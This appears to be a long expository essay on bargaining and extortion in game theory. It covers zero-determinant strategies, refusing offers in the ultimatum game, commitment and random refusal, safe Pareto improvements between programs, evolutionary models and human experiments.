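Once Omar cooperates unconditionally, Ana could earn even more by defecting in every round, as Hilbe and colleagues point out. She would get 5 per round and he would get 0. This outcome would still be on the Pareto frontier, but Omar would be worse off than under mutual defection, and if he were still learning he would stop cooperating. An extortioner therefore has to keep to its rule to profit over the long run.

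### Extortioners that meet resistance

Extortion fails when both players try it. If Ana's gain must be three times Omar's and his must be three times hers, then her gain must be nine times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. As the table shows, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Once both defect, neither cooperates again, and each gets only the mutual-defection payoff, as Adami and Hintze (2013) also found in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. This is one reason success against a single learner doesn't show that extortion would spread through a population.

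Tit for tat has the same effect. It makes the two players' average payoffs equal, while Ana's rule makes her gain above 1 three times Omar's. Both can be true only if neither gains anything, so each averages 1, although mutual cooperation would give them 3 each.

A partner can also refuse by always defecting. Compared with full cooperation, Omar then loses 10/11 of a point a round and Ana loses 30/11. If he refuses only partially, Ana still loses three points for every point he gives up. The higher her extortion factor, the more she loses relative to him.

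In the bachelor's thesis *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, Roemheld (2013) applies extortion strategies to other games with two players and two actions, and finds that the victim can sometimes extort the extortioner. This is possible when the amount a player can guarantee itself is higher than the lower of the two payoffs for matching moves. Chicken meets this condition because a player can guarantee 1.5 and mutual defection pays only 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both amounts are 1. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues look for behaviour that punishes another player enough to deter it while reducing the punisher's own payoff as little as possible.

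### The comparison with the ultimatum game

Whether refusing makes sense for Omar depends on whether he thinks Ana might change her rule. Press and Dyson distinguish two types of partner on this basis. An *evolutionary* player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering what the other player is thinking. A player with a *theory of mind* recognises that the other player has a strategy and could change it.

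An evolutionary player facing the extortioner's rule has no dilemma, because cooperating more always leads to the best available payoff and defecting brings no lasting advantage. Press and Dyson argue that for a player with a theory of mind, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game. Ana's extortion factor is a proposal for dividing the gains, and with χ = 3 she offers Omar a quarter of them. He can accept by cooperating or reject by defecting, and rejecting hurts them both.

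This comparison lets us convert acceptance thresholds into extortion factors. A partner who will not accept less than 40% of the gains will reject any factor above 1.5. If Ana discovers this and lowers χ from 3 to 1.5, she averages 3.31 and Omar 2.54. The surplus score rises from 91% to 96% because she defects against him less often, whereas the score for a deal over a fixed sum would not rise.

An ultimatum responder sees the offer and gives one answer, whereas Omar has to work out Ana's rule from her moves and can choose how much to cooperate. He also refuses while there are still rounds to play, so his refusal can influence what she does next.

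That influence disappears if Ana has fixed her rule and stopped paying attention, or "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it. Resisting then lowers Omar's score without changing her rule. Press and Dyson therefore advise an extortioner to leave the rule in place if the partner is an evolutionary player. If the partner has a theory of mind, they advise her to keep watching for signs of refusal and be ready to lower the factor, perhaps to 1. A partner who can't tell whether the extortioner is still watching doesn't know whether refusing will raise its score.

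Other zero-determinant strategies let a player set the opponent's average score at any value between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does, although players cannot set their own. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, Press proposes a treaty between two players who understand these strategies, in which each sets the other's average at 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, and if one broke the treaty, the other could lower that player's score for a while.

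## When refusing a beneficial offer pays

If Ana and Omar divide 100 units in an ultimatum game and never deal with each other again, a self-interested Omar should accept any positive offer, because refusing cannot change an offer that Ana has already made.

However, refusing may change what Ana offers next time, or what strangers offer Omar once they hear about it. If Ana can predict Omar's answer before she makes her offer, his readiness to refuse affects that offer too. The argument for accepting leaves out these effects, and any of them can make refusing profitable.

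### Cheap and expensive refusals

Suppose Ana and Omar play many rounds and Ana always proposes. She offers 1 every time, but if Omar refuses once she will offer 40 from then on. Let δ (delta), the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit received a round later. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If Omar always accepts, he gets

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

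If Omar refuses the first offer, he gets nothing now and 40 in every later round, which is worth 40δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is better if 40δ is greater than 1, that is, if δ exceeds 1/40, or 0.025. He should refuse even if there is only a 3% chance of another round.

If Ana had been offering 30, accepting would be worth 30/(1 − δ), and refusing would be better only if δ were above 30/40, or 0.75. Refusing would gain Omar only 10 in each later round, so he would need more than three of those rounds to make up for the 30 he turned down.

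Omar can rarely be sure that one refusal will be enough. With δ at 0.9, the table shows the minimum chance of raising the offer to 40 that makes a single refusal worthwhile, if Omar goes back to accepting when it fails. It also shows how many times in a row he could refuse without losing overall if the last refusal were sure to work.

| Offer Omar refuses | Lowest δ at which a sure refusal pays | Chance of success needed | Refusals he can afford | Ana's loss per unit Omar gives up |
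|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.3% | 35 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 3.7% | 13 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11% | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 33% | 2 | 2.3 |

When Omar refuses a very low offer, he loses almost nothing and Ana loses almost everything, so refusing is worth trying as a deterrent even if it will probably fail. Refusing an offer close to the one he wants makes sense only in a long relationship with someone who is likely to respond. A proposer who understands this can take advantage of it. If δ is 0.5, Ana can offer 21 and expect Omar to take it, because he would lose more than he gained by holding out for 40.

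As in the earlier tournament, a refusal that pays for Omar still lowers the pair's efficiency score.

### Reputation and commitment

Omar can also profit from refusing offers from people he will never meet again if later proposers can see his record. Suppose he faces many proposers in turn, each only once. At first they think there is a 1% chance that he refuses everything below 40 on principle, and they expect any responder to accept 40.

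A proposer who offers Omar 40 is sure to keep 60. If she offers 1, she keeps 99 only if he accepts, so she will do this only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below 39/99, or about 39%. A responder with principles would certainly refuse. By Bayes' rule, each time Omar refuses 1, the probability that he has such principles is therefore multiplied by at least 99/39, or about 2.5. Four refusals raise it from 1% to at least 41%. The next proposer then thinks a refusal is more than 39% likely, so she offers 40.

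Omar never has to refuse more than four low offers, whether or not he has any principles. Offers between 1 and 40 only speed this up, because a proposer tries them only when she is more confident that he will accept. But the argument assumes that each proposer cares only about her own deal. If Ana expected to meet Omar a hundred times, she might hold out too, to convince him that she never offers more than 1. The calculation does not determine which of them would give way.

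With a binding commitment, Omar would not have to refuse any offer. He could instruct an agent to turn down all offers below 40 and show Ana the instructions before she decides, and she would then offer 40.

*Ultimatum game*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argues that predictability can have the same effect without a formal commitment. Under *causal decision theory*, the standard account of rational choice, a responder considers only what accepting or refusing will cause, and so accepts 1 dollar out of 10. The article favors *logical decision theory*, in which a responder chooses a whole rule for answering offers, considering that the proposer may have worked out the rule in advance. On that view, refusing a low offer can be rational even in a single game. This requires the proposer to predict the responder accurately, which is more plausible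 for computer programs that can inspect each other than for strangers.

### A threshold can also extract

The main objection to this reasoning is that it works just as well for unreasonable demands. A responder that refuses every offer under 90 is a taker, even though it never proposes anything. Suppose Ana has been offering Omar 50 and he refuses in order to get 90. He gains from refusing if δ is above 50/90, or about 0.56, which is easier to meet than the 0.75 he needed to move from 30 to 40.

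A reputation for greed is harder to build. A proposer who meets a threshold of 90 keeps only 10, so she will still offer 50 unless she thinks the chance of refusal is above 80%. If proposers again start with a 1% suspicion, each refusal may raise later proposers' estimate by a factor of only 1.25, and Omar might have to refuse as many as 20 even splits. That would cost him 1,000 units, compared with 4 for refusing four offers of 1, and he would need 25 deals at 90 to recover the loss.

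Commitment removes that difference, because Omar can bind himself to a threshold of 90 as easily as to one of 40. *Ultimatum game* notes that a proposer who follows causal decision theory will then offer 9 dollars out of 10, since no other offer earns her anything. Ana could also bind herself first to offer only 1. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other knows. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how this can go wrong when two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may be locked in before they find out.

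So deterrence and extraction must differ in something other than the willingness to refuse. One consideration is what the refuser would get elsewhere. If another buyer will give Omar 90, his disagreement point is 90, and he and Ana have a surplus of only 10 to divide. Turning down 80 is then in his interest whatever effect it has on her. In a discussion of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a commenter uses the same test to distinguish threats from promises. A lender who repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying is doing what suits the lender anyway, so warning the borrower about it is not a threat. Samin agrees, unless someone has deliberately given the lender those interests to influence the borrower.

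That exception makes the test harder to apply. *Ultimatum game* says that nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field was not designed to extract anything. A program that refuses everything under 90 probably was designed to do so. Another commenter on Samin's post notes that because people swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, agents have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin answers that swerving is fine if it does not bring more boulders, but judging this requires knowing where the boulder came from.

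A simpler test is how an agent would do against a copy of itself. The refuser in the tournament offers 50 and accepts 40 or more, so two refusers always reach a deal. Two copies of an agent that offers 1 and refuses anything under 90 never reach one. An agent that insists on 90 as a responder but also offers 90 as a proposer passes, which seems right because it averages 50 if the roles alternate. The test is much less useful when the parties' positions differ, for example when one of them did most of the work that produced the 100 units.

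Incentives alone cannot determine which side adapts. A third commenter on Samin's post argues that a person making a threat and the target of the threat face the same choice. Each can adapt to the other or adopt a fixed rule and leave the other to adapt, and any reason for the target to be inflexible is also a reason for the threatener. The same difficulty arose when two extortioners met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

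### Refusing some of the time

Refusers can also fail to make a deal when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ana thinks she and Omar should split 100 equally, while Omar thinks he should get 60 because he needs the money more. If both refuse anything less than what they consider fair, they never make a deal. The same would happen if Omar thought he should get 50.01.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way for agents that disagree about fairness to still gain something from cooperating. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Both players therefore total 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect.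 Suppose the other player will cooperate in only three rounds but demands that the agent cooperate in all four. The agent would get 9 and the other player 14, which is Pareto efficient and better for both than 8. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should still refuse, because otherwise any player able to predict its behaviour would offer it only this bargain.

But he would let the agent accept an outcome of 10 for itself and 11 for the other player. Both then get less than the 12 the agent considers fair, so the other player gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. An agent can prepare a list of such bargains, each a little worse for both sides than the one before, and settle where its list meets the other player's. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea to more players, each with a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not regard as exploitation.

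When Ana and Omar divide a fixed sum in full, Ana gains whatever Omar loses. Omar can keep her from gaining on average by refusing unfair demands at random. *Ultimatum game* credits this idea to Yudkowsky "in private discussion", and Samin takes it from Yudkowsky's web novel *planecrash*, in which children learn it by dividing 12 sweets. If Ana demands an amount d above the fair 50, Omar accepts with a probability slightly below 50/d. Ana then receives slightly less than d × 50/d = 50 on average, so she cannot gain by demanding more than half.

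| Ana demands | Omar accepts with probability just under | Omar's average | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.909 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 0.833 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 0.667 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 99 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

If Omar always refused, they would lose all 100 units in every row and he would get nothing. Both policies give Ana a reason to offer an even split, and if she does, no surplus is lost. She may still demand more because she has made a mistake, holds a different view of fairness, or has committed herself to the demand. Random refusal then saves at least half the surplus on average. It helps Omar most when the offer is only slightly unfair, which is also when refusing outright would lose him the most. If she demands 99, he gets about half a unit on average.

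The acceptance probability must be below 50/d because at exactly 50/d Ana would average 50 whatever she demanded and would have no reason to prefer the even split. How far below depends on which other responders she might be facing. *Ultimatum game* gives an example in which most responders accept an offer of 30 with a probability of 70%, so the proposer averages 49. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time, a proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering 30 than by offering 50. The stricter responders then have to refuse more often to make up for the lenient ones.

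The more a refusal harms the person making the demand, the less often it is needed to deter them. In Samin's version of Chicken, a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who has committed to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still make the commitment unprofitable, because its expected payoff is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2.

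Random refusal works less well when the proposer can come back with another offer. Ana could open by demanding 90, which Omar accepts a little over half the time, and offer an even split whenever he refuses. A commenter on Samin's post calculates that she would then average about 70 and he about 30. Samin suggests that Omar should reject all her opening offers, explain his rule, and make clear that a random refusal ends the negotiation. The commenter replies that people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, such as learning that their alternative was worse than they thought, and that ruling this out would lose many good deals.

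Omar's rule also has to be known in advance. A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected rules of this kind to solve the problem of incompatible demands. DiGiovanni replied that such rules deter only people who know about them when making their own commitments. Someone who wrongly expected Omar to give in may already have made a binding demand, which his rule cannot undo.

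Ana thinks she and Omar should each get 50 of the 100 units, while Omar thinks he should get 60. When Omar proposes, he demands 60, and Ana accepts with a probability of about 0.833. When Ana proposes, she demands 50, and Omar accepts with a probability of about 40/50, or 0.8, because he thinks she deserves 40. If they take turns, Omar averages 45 units per game and Ana 36.7, and they lose 18.3 between them. Omar would have averaged 50 if he had thought an even split was fair. Ana could get 40 by always giving in to him, so she sacrifices 3.3 units per game to avoid rewarding his claim. If he would never change his mind and nobody else were watching, she would be better off giving in.

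Stuart Armstrong, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, proposed a less wasteful rule under which each person receives what the *other* considers that person's fair share. Ana would get 40 and Omar 50, which is better for both and leaves only 10 units unused. Neither could gain by exaggerating their own claim, since their opinion determines only what the other person gets. For the same reason, each could cut the other's share without losing anything, out of spite or as a threat. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a person who cuts the other's share further also reduces their own.

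Refusing beneficial offers improves incentives but reduces efficiency. *Ultimatum game* reports that Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining rule can always reach the Pareto frontier without giving people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. If so, an efficiency score of 100% among agents who disagree about fairness suggests that some can be exploited or that they have settled the disagreement another way.

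### Safe Pareto improvements

Ana and Omar might also try to make their failures less harmful without deciding who is right. But people who expect to win see little reason to compromise. In Chicken, two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) observe in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver who expects the other to swerve would regard the coin toss as a loss.

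A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how people bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Neither has to lower its demands, and both avoid the destruction of a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such changes by replacing the original game with another that has the same structure and better payoffs. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver can also concede, getting 0 while the other gets 8. Nobody would concede voluntarily, but with binding promises and side payments the drivers can use this option to raise the other payoffs. Each driver then gets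 −2 in a crash and 4 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other still gets 5. Each of these payoffs v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice as before. The main assumption is that they would play both games in the same way, in which case neither can be worse off in the new one.

There are usually many possible improvements on a failed deal, and people can disagree about which to use. If Omar says he will accept any of them, Ana can insist on the one that suits her best. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) show that an agent can safely promise to accept improvements up to the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome.

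Their example is a meeting that two people can hold in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they do not meet and both get 0. Each person's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). If both insist on their favourite slot, they get nothing, but they could agree in advance to fall back on the third.

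In the formal model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. If the programs' usual behaviour would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program produces a set of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs carry out an efficient improvement from the overlap. Otherwise, they behave as usual.

Suppose Omar's set leaves out a fallback at the minimum. He can add outcomes that give Ana no more than her minimum, or no more than she was already getting if that is higher, without giving her a reason to bargain harder. If he added outcomes that were better for her, his promise to accept improvements would start to invite worse offers. She could profit by removing his favourite outcome from her own set, so that the programs would have to choose one of the new ones.

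DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player who maximises expected payoff never expects to do worse by adding outcomes up to their Pareto meet minimum. If all players add these outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff, each is guaranteed at least that minimum. The players need not agree on what is fair or predict each other correctly. The proof assumes that they know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and are certain that nobody will punish them for adding these outcomes.

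DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher guarantee is possible under the same assumptions. In games where the players cannot both get their best result, there are always beliefs under which they end up barely above the minimum, even after many rounds of renegotiation. This happens when each player expects the other to make a large concession at the end, so both make only tiny ones.

The guarantee's value depends on the game. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, two Bully players get 1 each, while the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1.5, so the guarantee would add half a point for each player. It is worth almost nothing when people divide a fixed sum. If the possible divisions of 100 units run from (99, 1) to (1, 99), the Pareto meet minimum is 1 unit each. If they include (100, 0) and (0, 100), it is 0, the same as with no deal.

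A more generous fallback would weaken deterrence. Suppose that whenever Omar refuses, he and Ana each receive 40 instead of nothing. Without the fallback, Ana prefers demanding 99 to an even split only if she thinks the probability that he will accept is above 50/99, or 0.505. With it, the probability need only be above 10/59, or 0.17, because a failed demand leaves her just 10 worse off than an even split. Omar would have to refuse about five times in six to discourage her.

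DiGiovanni recognises this problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A player could guard against it by taking part in a safe Pareto improvement only if the other player's demands are the same as they would be if the first player did not take part. A stricter version requires the demands to be the same as if the other player had known beforehand that the first would not take part. Someone who demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 without the prospect of a fallback, meets the first condition and fails the second.

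DiGiovanni leaves open which condition is necessary. He also says that the renegotiation program in the 2025 paper needs revising, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which "invites exploitation". The program should offer the fallback only if the other side did not bargain harder because of it. To enforce that, a player must be able to verify what the other would have demanded had there been no fallback.

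## Evolutionary models of refusal and extortion

In the previous section, Omar refused low offers because he expected better ones to follow. Evolutionary models leave out that foresight. Members of a population play each other using fixed strategies, and each strategy spreads in proportion to what it earns. If takers make up 20% of a population and earn 110 when the average is 100, they make up 22% of the next generation. The increase can represent inheritance, where successful individuals leave more offspring, or imitation, where people copy whoever does well. Most models also include mutation, which occasionally introduces a different strategy.

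An evolutionary model can show whether a disposition could spread when rare or persist once common, but not why a particular person or machine has it. The model would look the same whether a refuser inherited the habit, copied it or reasoned its way to it. In *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, van Schoor (2025) uses evolution both as a metaphor for players learning from experience and as a possible explanation of where norms and preferences first came from.

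### Refusal with and without information

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a reduced ultimatum game that allows only two offers, high and low, both below half. Suppose these are 40 and 10 out of 100, and everyone plays both roles with each partner. Takers offer 10 and accept anything, accepters offer 40 and accept anything, and refusers offer 40 and reject 10. A fourth strategy, offering 10 and rejecting 10, never earns more than the taker strategy and dies out. The table shows what a player earns from the two games with each partner.

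| | Against a taker | Against an accepter | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taker** | 100 | 130 | 40 |
| **Accepter** | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| **Refuser** | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Takers earn 30 more than accepters whether their partner is a taker or an accepter, so takers always displace accepters. Refusers can survive against takers if they start as more than 40% of the population, because too many of the takers' offers then fail.

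Accepters undermine this defence. Without takers, accepters and refusers earn the same, so their shares drift at random. When a few takers appear, an accepter earns 70 from each of them and a refuser only 60, so accepters increase relative to refusers. Once accepters outnumber refusers by more than two to one, a new taker averages more than 100 and takers spread. Nowak and colleagues show that any mixture of the three strategies eventually becomes a population of takers.

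Suppose proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted low offers. Those who normally offer 40 then offer that responder less, say 30 on average.

| | Against a taker | Against an accepter | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taker** | 100 | 120 | 30 |
| **Accepter** | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| **Refuser** | 70 | 110 | 100 |

Refusers now earn 10 more than accepters against both accepters and refusers, so a population without takers moves towards refusal instead of drifting away from it. This happens however small the reduction is. Takers can still win if they start as more than 70% of a population in which everyone else is a refuser. But refusers win from a wider range of starting points, so they prevail in the long run if random changes keep disturbing the population.

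Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players whose offers and thresholds could take any value between 0 and 1. Each player played about 50 rounds per generation in each role. Offspring inherited their parent's offer and threshold with a random change of at most 0.005. Proposers usually offered the smaller of their usual offer and the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted, but one time in ten they tested the responder with an offer up to 0.1 below their usual one. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds stayed close to zero. The more players heard about each accepted offer, the closer both came to one half, with thresholds slightly below offers.

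The result depends partly on the rule that a player's offer and threshold could not add up to more than 1, so nobody could demand more as a responder than they kept as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues note that without this rule, perfect information leads proposers to give away almost everything. The model therefore explains why refusing can be advantageous, but it excludes by assumption the greedy thresholds discussed in the previous section.

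Van Schoor raises a different problem. Responders can become known for refusing low offers only if proposers make enough of them. The simulation assumes that test offers reveal who refuses. Van Schoor instead makes the available information depend on how people play, and considers both a bad reputation that harms responders and a good one that benefits them. The two reputations reinforce each other and can produce nearly equal splits, even in societies that start without a norm of splitting that way.

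### Chance and mistakes as an alternative

People in laboratories often refuse low offers in anonymous games played only once, where reputation should not matter. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, argue that randomness is enough to explain this. They add that competition between groups cannot explain it, because a group of takers has the same average earnings as a group that shares fairly. Selection between groups, like an efficiency score, depends on how much is earned and not on how it is divided.

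In the model, 100 individuals play each other in both roles. The chance that others copy an individual with average payoff π is proportional to exp(wπ), where w is the strength of selection. If w is 1, someone who earns 1.0 is about 11% more likely to be copied than someone who earns 0.9. If w is 100, the higher earner is about 22,000 times as likely to be copied. When selection is weak, a strategy that earns less can therefore spread by luck. Mutation occasionally gives an individual a new offer and threshold, each drawn at random from 0 to 1.

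Randomness might help refusers because, as the previous section showed, a responder who rejects a very low offer loses much less than the proposer does. Selection therefore removes stingy proposers faster than it removes refusers, and proposers do better by offering somewhat more than responders usually require. Across a range of settings, Rand and colleagues found average offers of 30–50% and average acceptance thresholds of 25–40%, close to the averages in experiments.

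Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, attribute most of this result to how mutation works in the model. A mutant's threshold averages 0.5 whatever its parent's was, so in a population with thresholds near zero, almost every mutation raises the threshold. When they limited each mutation to a change of at most 0.1, average offers and thresholds fell. They could restore the averages to laboratory levels only by making selection much weaker.

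However, weakening selection can produce almost any average from near zero, when selection is very strong, to 0.5, when there is none. Choosing a value of w in between can therefore match the laboratory average without explaining it. Very weak selection also fails to match the variation seen in experiments. Nearly everyone in the simulated population has the same strategy at any given moment, and that strategy changes greatly over time. In experiments, people within a population differ a lot, and populations resemble each other much more than the simulations predict.

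Akdeniz and van Veelen's most general test uses the whole distribution of thresholds. If refusing never brings a benefit, selection always favours lower thresholds, so thresholds should become rarer as they increase from zero. In the eight laboratory studies they pooled, fewer people had thresholds below 25% than between 25% and 50%. They conclude that this rules out every model in which refusals persist only because of noise.

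The two papers disagree about what the original model produces. Rand and colleagues had anticipated the objection about drift. They reported that the most common combination of offer and threshold was fair as long as selection was not too strong, and that results were similar with small mutations. But van Schoor found a related weakness in an older model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, which also relies on mutation. Its relatively equal splits did not survive random disturbances in finite populations.

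The remaining explanation is that being a refuser brings better offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this *commitment*, because each refusal still leaves the refuser worse off and the benefit comes from others knowing about the disposition to refuse. Others can learn of it from a public record, but Akdeniz and van Veelen cite evidence that even without one, people can predict with some success who will refuse.

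They also rebuilt Nowak and colleagues' model without the restriction on offers and thresholds. In this version, proposers know a responder's threshold with a fixed probability, and how far they adjust their offers to meet it also evolves. As that probability rises, so do average thresholds and offers to responders whose thresholds are unknown. When proposers always know the threshold, responders rather than proposers can claim nearly everything. Commitment therefore explains why people refuse, but something else must keep their demands near one half. The evidence for the commitment explanation is also mostly indirect, because the laboratory data count against rival explanations more clearly than they confirm it.

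### Extortion in a single population

Two extortioners hold each other to the payoff from mutual defection. The more common extortioners become in a population, the more often they meet each other and receive only this payoff.

Adami and Hintze use a related strategy from Press and Dyson's family to illustrate the problem. It holds every opponent to 2 points a round in the usual prisoner's dilemma. They matched it against *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The controlling strategy wins each match by about 2.45 to 2. But it also holds copies of itself to 2, while two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate and earn 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns more overall in any mix of the two strategies, and it drove the other strategy to extinction from every starting share they tried. Simulations with 1,024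 agents gave the same result.

By the same calculation, however, the controlling strategy earns about 3.67 against a player who always cooperates. Such players earn 3 against each other, so the controlling strategy displaces them.

Adami and Hintze found that such strategies could do better if they recognised their own kind and cooperated with it. Such a group could take over a population of constant defectors if it started as more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

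Small populations can favour both extortion and refusal. Hilbe and colleagues studied a dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. When players could respond to the previous round in any way, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about 10 or fewer. In a population of two, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the other player's, and an extortioner never earns less than its partner. In a large population, its total earnings across all partners matter more than whether it earns more than each one. For refusal, Nowak and colleagues cite a calculation that, in a group of N people, a player benefits from rejecting offers below 1/N of the total because doing so holds back a rival.

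Extortioners can still help cooperation evolve in larger populations. Constant defectors can block cooperation for a long time, but an extortioner among them earns the same as they do, so extortioners can become common by chance. Players using win-stay, lose-shift then displace the extortioners, and the population ends up cooperating.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs and found that *generous* strategies win in large populations. These strategies control how the players share losses instead of gains. If a partner's defections bring the players below the 2 points each they would get from mutual cooperation, the generous player loses more than the partner does.

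A generous player never outscores its partner. It succeeds because it earns the full 2 points with its own kind and makes defection unprofitable for others. When selection is weak in a population of N players, a generous strategy can resist replacement by any other strategy as long as the partner loses at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) points for each point the generous player loses. This threshold is 0.58 for 10 players and 0.51 for 100, and it approaches one half as the population grows.

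The same measure applies to other cooperative strategies.

| Strategy | What happens to the partner for each point the player loses |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Gains 0.33 |
| Tit for tat that forgives two defections in three | Neither gains nor loses |
| Generous strategy that resists replacement among 100 players | Loses at least 0.51, but less than 1 |
| Tit for tat | Loses 1 |

The random refusals described in the previous section, which are just strong enough to cancel the gain from an unfair demand, would also be close to zero on this scale. Stewart and Plotkin derived their condition for the repeated dilemma, so it does not show that such refusals would fail in an ultimatum game.

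In simulations, 1,000 separate populations of 100 players all began with extortion strategies, and on average they evolved towards generosity. When mutants could use any rule based on the last round, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous strategies were almost absent.

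### When accepters let takers in

In the reduced ultimatum game without information, takers can invade a mixture of accepters and refusers if the accepters' share is above

(100 − high offer)/(100 − low offer)

With offers of 50 and 1, the threshold is 50/99, or 50.5%. This is also the acceptance probability below which demanding 99 earns less than demanding 50 in the discussion of random refusal. The two match because a taker who can't tell partners apart has the same expected earnings whether half of them always accept or all of them accept half the time.

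Refusers thus protect accepters, who lose no earnings from refused deals. Accepters earn as much as refusers before takers arrive and more when the first takers appear, so differences in earnings do not keep the accepters' share below the limit. A developer who kept the agents with the highest efficiency scores would also increase the accepters' share, because only refusers would have failed deals with those first takers. Takers accept each other's low offers, so once they enter the population they can take it over completely, and the final population is as efficient as the one they replaced.

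Exploiters can also invade a population of unconditional cooperators in the repeated dilemma, but they don't take over completely. In Hilbe and colleagues' game, a rare extortioner with an extortion factor of 2 averages 2.29 a round among unconditional cooperators, who earn 2 from each other. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and earn nothing from those encounters. If only these two strategies exist, extortioners stop spreading at 20% of the population, where everyone averages 1.83. With a factor of 10, they reach 69% and everyone averages only 0.79. A score based on total earnings would fall accordingly.

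The limit disappears if the extortioners belong to a separate population, as buyers or sellers might, and so never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 *symbionts*, smaller organisms that live with it. Everyone began by cooperating unconditionally. When both sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by cooperating less. But over 1,000 host generations, the hosts evolved to extort, the symbionts adapted by cooperating, and the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts benefited from adapting slowly because an extortioner, as noted earlier, has to keep to its rule.

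Responders who adapt too readily face a similar risk in the ultimatum game. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models separate populations of proposers and responders who meet the same partner repeatedly. Each round, the proposer makes a high or low offer while the responder demands a high or low amount. Suppose the responder starts by demanding 50 out of 100 but then copies the proposer's last move. A proposer who always offers 10 gets nothing in the first round and 90 in every later one, whereas always offering 50 would bring 50 each round. The low offers earn more if the chance of another round is above 50/90, or an average of more than 2.25 rounds. Mandal and colleagues find a critical length of this kind. In shorter games, fair division can persist when both sides copy each other. In longer games, it persists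 when proposers copy and responders always demand the fair share.

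## Experiments with human bargainers

Evolutionary models show which ways of bargaining could spread through a population. To find out how people bargain, economists and psychologists give them real money to divide. The players usually make their decisions in private, never learn who their partner is, and take home what they earn.

### Offers and refusals

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Their responders often refused low offers, and hundreds of later experiments had similar results. *Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) reports that the most common offers in these experiments are 40–50% of the money, and that responders frequently refuse offers below 25%. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (Fehr and Henrich, 2003) lists refusals of positive offers in Israel, Japan, Russia, Indonesia, the United States and many European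 countries.

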